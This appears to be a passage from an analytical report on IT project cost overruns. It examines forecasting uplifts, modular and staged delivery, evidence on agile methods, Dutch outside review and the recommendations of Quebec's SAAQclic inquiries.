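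In Park's figures, the median British road project finished 5.9 percent under budget, which suggests that teams did not spend everything they got. If its budget included the usual uplift of 15 percent, that project cost about 1.08 times the original estimate (0.941 × 1.15) and used roughly half of the uplift. The figures aren't enough to tell whether it needed that money. If IT teams also used half of their uplift, and that uplift was 50 percent (P80), a typical project that now finishes on budget would cost 25 percent more.

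Cantarelli and colleagues worry that funders will resist the full uplift and agree to 20 or 30 percent instead, which would give teams room to spend more but wouldn't cover a serious overrun.

Planners can also cancel out an uplift by lowering their estimate. If they want a budget of 120 and know that a reviewer will add 50 percent, they can submit an estimate of 80. If the project then costs 120, the records show a 50 percent overrun, which makes the uplift look correct. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend separating the people who make the estimate from those who apply the uplift, and rewarding accurate forecasts. Separation alone wouldn't stop planners who know the official uplift from lowering their estimate to offset it.

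To find out whether larger budgets raise costs, researchers would have to compare what owners paid for similar results, for example per kilometre of road or per software function. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest starting with classroom experiments. Two sets of teams could build the same small system with different budgets, and the difference in spending would show how much of the extra money the better-funded teams used.

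### Do projects from 2002 to 2014 still count?

The projects in the 2022 IT dataset finished between 2002 and 2014. A company that approves a system in 2026 may not finish it until 2029 or later, so it would be relying on projects that finished at least 15 years before its own. Technology and working methods have changed a great deal since those earlier projects finished.

Reference class forecasting uses the ratio of actual to estimated cost, so new technology affects it only if costs and estimates change by different proportions. If new programming tools halve the cost of a system and planners halve their estimates, the ratio stays the same. If planners still estimate 100 from old experience but the system now costs 75, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the old uplifts are too high. If they expect too much from the tools and estimate 60, the ratio rises to 1.25.

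The ratios seem to change slowly, since overruns in the dataset showed no measurable trend. McKinsey's data, which run to 2017, gave a similar average, but they overlap with the academic data, and neither source covers the years since.

An organisation can check old uplifts against its own recent projects. If the P80 is still right, about ten of its last 50 projects should have exceeded it, though anything from 5 to 15 could be due to chance. Checking the tail takes much longer, because an organisation would need about 220 finished projects to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the share of projects costing more than twice their estimates had halved from 10.6 percent.

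Recent data can also understate overruns. Among projects approved in 2023, the quick ones will have finished by 2026, while those in serious trouble will still be running. Adding only the finished projects to the reference class would make overruns appear to shrink even if project performance had not improved. To avoid this, the forecaster can group projects by year of approval and use a year's results only when nearly all its projects have finished or been cancelled.

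## Other remedies: smaller modules, shorter projects and outside review

Reference class forecasting corrects the budget, while other remedies aim to prevent the overrun. Researchers and public inquiries advise owners to build systems from largely independent parts, deliver them in small steps, and have outsiders review the work. Some of this advice is supported by data, mostly from small software projects or other industries. The rest relies on case studies and the judgement of experienced people.

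### The test of modular projects

In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether modularity reduces cost risk. They coined the term "modular native" for anything made from a basic building block that was modular from the start. A solar farm qualifies because it repeats the same solar cell many times. They classed four of their 23 project types (solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines) as modular native and compared them with the other 19.

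| | Four modular types | Other 19 types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 612 | 10,399 |
| Mean cost overrun | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| Share above 1.5 (percent) | 8.3 | 18.7 |
| Tail index | 2.63 | 0.97 |

The tail indices differ more than the means do. Of 100 modular projects whose ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds some high value, about 16 would exceed twice that value, compared with about 51 of 100 in the other group. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the two groups face fundamentally different kinds of risk, which explains why modular building succeeds and bespoke building often fails.

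The way they formed the groups undermines the test. They ranked the project types by mean overrun, noticed that those at the top looked modular, and classed the top four as modular natives. Any cut through a list ranked by overrun will put the types with lower overruns on one side, so the small p-values are weak evidence that modularity matters. Roads come just below the cut, with a mean of 1.15 against 1.14 for pipelines. Moving roads into the modular group would widen the gap between the two group means from 42 percentage points to about 49.

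The same grouping would be strong evidence if someone had chosen it without seeing the overruns, because there are 8,855 ways to pick four types out of 23. A panel of engineers could rate the 23 types for modularity without knowing how they performed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of modularity, and ask other researchers to repeat the test with more and better data.

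The modular group also consists mostly of pipelines, which make up 437 of its 612 projects and 42 of the 51 that overran by more than half. For solar farms, falling prices may explain part of the good record. According to the same paper, solar panels became 90 percent cheaper over a decade, or about 21 percent a year. If panels are a third of a farm's cost and the developer buys them a year after the final investment decision, the price fall alone would put the final cost about 7 percent below the estimate, unless the estimate had already allowed for it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could fairly reply that modularity made panels cheaper, but an IT department can't expect similar savings on its components.

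IT accounts for just over half of the comparison group. Removing it leaves 18 types with a mean overrun of 1.33 and halves the gap to 21 points. The test therefore shows that pipelines and solar farms stay closer to budget than IT projects do, but nobody measured modularity within IT, so it doesn't show whether a modular IT system stays closer to budget than a tightly linked one.

### Modules and stages within IT

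The 2022 study of IT costs by Flyvbjerg and colleagues has no data on how closely the components of each system were linked. It cites earlier research that dividing software into small modules improves its design and makes it easier to adapt. The team advises managers to find the components with the most links and give them extra resources early, and suggests keeping the people who build linked components in close contact. The advice is sensible, but it relies partly on the team's simulation of linked components, which nobody has tested on real projects.

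Simple arithmetic gives another reason to divide a project. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of costing its estimate of 100 million and a 10 percent chance of costing 900 million. The owner could instead build it in ten stages of 10 million, each with a 10 percent chance of costing 90 million. If trouble in one stage doesn't affect the others, the totals look like this:

| | One project | Ten independent stages |
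|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (millions) | 180 | 180 |
| Chance of finishing on budget (percent) | 90 | 35 |
| P50 (millions) | 100 | 180 |
| P95 (millions) | 900 | 340 |

Dividing the work into stages makes some overrun much more likely but a ruinous one very unlikely. A firm that could survive a bill of 340 million but not one of 900 million should prefer the stages, even though they cost the same on average. The firm can also stop the project or change the design after a bad stage, which would lower the average cost.

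This holds only if the stages are independent. If they share a component that goes wrong, they may all overrun together, which would put P95 back at 900 million. Cutting one plan into ten contracts therefore achieves little if nothing works until the tenth is complete. Small size doesn't seem to be enough either, since small projects in the 2022 dataset had tails about as fat as those of large ones. Shorter projects carried less cost risk in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data, though they were probably also simpler.

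Quebec's procurement watchdog, the Autorité des marchés publics, examined 11 public digital projects. Most organisations planned a "big bang", in which the whole system arrives at the end, even for projects they called agile. Several said the way they divided the work contributed to their difficulties, because the releases were too ambitious or too many teams worked in parallel. Some of the better performers delivered working functions one after another.

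The watchdog doesn't compare the costs of the two groups, and 11 projects would be too few for a reliable comparison. Some systems are also easier to divide than others. An agency can move its online forms to new software one at a time, but it may have to replace a central register of drivers all at once, or pay to run two registers side by side. Projects delivered in stages may therefore have gone better partly because they were simpler.

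### Flexible and agile development

Sequential or "waterfall" development completes each phase, from analysis and design to programming and testing, before starting the next. Agile teams work in short cycles, in which they deliver a small working part, get comments from users and adjust what they build next. The 2022 dataset doesn't record which method a project used, so it can't show whether agile projects have fewer extreme overruns. The best evidence on ordinary overruns comes from Norwegian surveys, most of them by Jørgensen and his colleagues.

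Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2005), in *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, interviewed project managers at 18 companies in 2003 and took estimates and results from company records rather than from memory. Of the 42 projects analysed, 19 used a flexible method (incremental, evolutionary or agile) and 23 used a sequential one.

| | Flexible | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effort overrun (percent) | 24 | 55 |
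| Median effort overrun (percent) | 1 | 60 |
| Mean schedule overrun (percent) | 14 | 34 |
| Median schedule overrun (percent) | 6 | 11 |
| Functions delivered, mean (percent of plan) | 106 | 106 |

The difference in effort was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference in schedule was not (p = 0.36). Managers in both groups reported delivering slightly more than planned, so flexible teams do not appear to have stayed within their estimates by dropping functions. The two groups had also estimated their work in similar ways, and flexible projects rarely revised their estimates.

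The advantage is smaller when hours are counted instead of projects. Together, the flexible projects used 24 percent more hours than estimated and the sequential ones 38 percent more. The projects were also small, averaging 3,125 hours, or less than two years of work for one person. They are therefore weak evidence about systems that take hundreds of people several years to build, and 42 projects are far too few to measure the risk of extreme overruns.

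Many people in the software industry believe that agile methods suit only small projects. Jørgensen (2019) examined the role of project size in *Relations between Project Size, Agile Practices and Successful Software Development*. Some relevant data come from a 2015 software management seminar in Oslo, where participants described 101 recent projects. About a quarter had budgets above 10 million euros. The participants rated 54 percent of all the projects as at least acceptable on cost, time and client benefits.

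Only nine of the medium and large projects had used non-agile methods, and none of them was acceptable on all three measures. If each had had a 54 percent chance of being acceptable, this would happen about once in 1,100 times, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. Hindsight is a more likely explanation. The participants judged how agile a project had been after they knew its outcome, and someone who believes in agile methods may decide that a failed project was never really agile.

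A team's practices seem to matter more than the name of its method. *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success in Delivering Client Benefits* (Jørgensen, 2016) covers 63 Norwegian software professionals who described their last project and 64 others who answered a follow-up survey. Agile projects generally did better than the rest, but those without frequent deliveries, or without the freedom to change the scope as users' needs became clearer, were less successful than average at delivering benefits. If the same applies in Quebec, the watchdog's "agile" projects that released everything at the end had little to gain from being called agile.

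The survey also found that finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions was a poor guide to whether the client benefited. Planning for benefits before the project and managing them during the work were better indicators. Holgeid and Jørgensen's *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects* found similar links among projects that 71 professionals completed between 2016 and 2018. These remedies may therefore improve benefits more than costs, although both surveys relied on respondents' own views of the benefits.

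### Are agile projects easier to begin with?

If managers choose agile methods for easy projects, agile projects will do better even if the method has no effect. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change* (2018) surveyed 70 people working for software suppliers about their last project, and gives some idea of how agile projects differ from others. Of the projects described, 74 percent were agile. Among these, 62 percent had budgets below 1 million euros, compared with 44 percent of the others. Agile projects were also less likely to have changed their requirements because of poor initial analysis (22 against 44 percent), so they may have had better-prepared clients.

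However, the agile projects were harder in another way, because half of them changed more than 30 percent of their requirements during the work, compared with about a quarter of the other projects. This makes it difficult to say which group had the easier task.

The survey also suggests that agile methods help mainly when requirements change a lot. Among projects with fewer changes, respondents rated cost control a success in 38 percent of the agile projects and 50 percent of the others. Among projects with many changes, they rated it a success in half of the agile projects and in none of the non-agile ones, though there were only four non-agile projects in this group. Agile projects with many changes also did better if they delivered working software more than four times a year. A company replacing its payroll system under stable rules may therefore gain less from agile methods than one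 designing a new service for customers.

Size can't explain the results from 2003, because the flexible and sequential projects were about equally large. But the managers of four of the 19 flexible projects credited good collaboration with the client for their accurate estimates, while no manager of the 23 sequential projects did. Frequent deliveries could have produced that collaboration, or cooperative clients may have been more willing to accept a flexible method.

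Larger surveys disagree about agile methods. *Does agile work*, a summary from the Association for Project Management, a British professional body, reports that agile methods have a positive effect on success. ITPro's *‘It’s time to question agile’s cult following’* reports the opposite, citing a survey of more than 600 British and American software engineers for the book *Impact Engineering*. Agile projects in that survey were 268 percent more likely to fail, or nearly four times as likely. A gap this wide probably comes more from how each survey defined "agile" and "failure" than from the projects.

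Agile methods don't remove the need for preparation either. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change* cites Serrador and Pinto's study of 1,002 projects, in which the most successful projects put the most effort into specifying requirements before they began. In Quebec, the watchdog found teams that neglected design to start programming quickly, partly because they misunderstood what agile development requires. One of the more successful projects had a detailed design before it invited bids.

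### The Dutch review council

Outside review could counter several causes of overruns. A reviewer has less reason than the project's own managers to be optimistic or to hide bad news, and may spot a risky connection between systems that the team has overlooked. The Netherlands has a permanent body for this, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing. Its two tasks are to give opinions on government IT projects and systems and to spread knowledge about managing them, according to a letter to parliament from the junior interior minister (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024).

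The council selects projects by risk. In 2025 it issued 20 opinions and a follow-up to an earlier one, according to the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), the junior economics minister. Parliament can also request opinions. The government said during the debate on the council's founding law that Parliament can do so for the IT projects of the police and the judiciary's administrative council (Tweede Kamer, *Wet Adviescollege ICT-toetsing*, 2023). The law doesn't otherwise treat those two bodies like ministries, though both often ask for advice voluntarily.

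In September 2025 the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2025) called for a thorough revision of the approach to Pulse, a project at UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, so that people would continue to receive the right payments. It advised UWV to plan around results, involve people who know the subject, and work out how to prove step by step that the new software does what the old software did. Such a comparison would expose errors while they are still cheap to correct and before they affect anyone's payments.

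The council's general advice is similar. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Jaarrapportage 2023* recommends replacing troublesome old systems gradually, stating exactly which problem a project has to solve, and leaving projects room to adapt. The *Jaarrapportage 2025* puts more weight on the people in charge, asking them to take responsibility for digital security and to invest throughout each system's life instead of waiting until it needs replacing.

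Review can prevent an overrun only if someone acts on it. In 2025 the Dutch government was still preparing a proposal to improve how ministries follow up the council's opinions. The number of opinions therefore does not measure the council's effect.

A simple comparison of costs would not reveal that effect. Because the council picks risky projects, those it reviews will probably overrun more than the rest, even if its advice helps. Comparing ministries that followed the advice with those that ignored it could make the advice look more effective than it is, because the first group may be better managed. If the council scored every project for risk, researchers could compare projects just above and just below the score that triggers a review. The two groups would be almost equally risky, so a difference in their overruns would be good evidence of the reviews' effect. But even with 20 reviews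 a year, it would take a long time to detect an effect on extreme overruns.

### What Quebec's inquiries recommended

The first of the 26 recommendations from the Gallant inquiry into SAAQclic was to build up expertise inside government, according to CP24's *Quebec insurance board scandal report reveals officials lied to conceal project costs* (2026). The insurance board had told the inquiry that some subcontractors received up to almost seven times the maximum salary of a Quebec public servant. The public service union argues that the shortage of government IT staff directly raises the cost of projects. The union has an interest in more public jobs, and a high rate of pay doesn't show how many extra hours a project needed. But a government without its own experts has trouble judging whether a supplier's price or timetable is realistic.

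The inquiry also proposed a "tiger team" of experts who could step in when a public digital project runs into trouble. The contractors had sent their own "tiger team" to the insurance board when the project went wrong. Managers there already knew about the rising costs and hid them from politicians, so a government team would need to report to somebody outside the agency it was helping.

The Autorité des marchés publics reached a similar conclusion in its report of May 2026. The first of its nine recommendations would give a central unit under the Treasury Board's secretariat oversight of digital projects and have the ministry for cybersecurity and digital affairs concentrate on technical advice. This would remove the conflict of interest at the insurance board, where the head of the programme also received the reports of its overruns.

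The watchdog would also separate the approval of a project's purpose from the approval of its technology. An organisation would have to show that it understood its needs before it could ask for money for a particular system. This should make it harder to start with a product and look for a justification afterwards. Other recommendations include compulsory qualifications for the people who run large projects and a common framework for estimating costs. Both reports favour grouping related projects into programmes, so that the government can approve the overall direction and then decide on the smaller projects one at a time.

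The last of the nine recommendations is that organisations guarantee their own staff will have time for the project. The watchdog describes one project in which the supplier had to stop work because nobody at the agency was free to check it, and the supplier's staff moved to other jobs. In another, the supplier carried on without the checks, built something the agency couldn't use and had to correct it. Agile methods make this problem more pressing, because users need time to look at frequent deliveries and comment on them.

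The watchdog found that public bodies awarded fixed-price contracts before the design was detailed enough, which led to disputes, delays and extra costs. This agrees with Jørgensen's 2016 Norwegian survey, in which fixed-price projects, and those where clients chose suppliers mainly for a low price, delivered fewer benefits than others. Some suppliers told the watchdog that tenders should give more weight to quality. Suppliers would benefit from this change, but the survey suggests that clients might too.

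There is less evidence for central oversight and compulsory qualifications. The case for them in the two Quebec reports is based on what went wrong in particular cases, not on a comparison of places with and without them. Quebec could make that comparison itself, because the watchdog wants the province to keep standardised data on all its digital projects and to involve universities in evaluating the changes. If the government introduced the new rules in some randomly chosen agencies two years before the rest, the universities could compare overruns between the two groups. They would need the estimate from the final investment decision for every project, including those that an agency later cancelled or gave a new budget.
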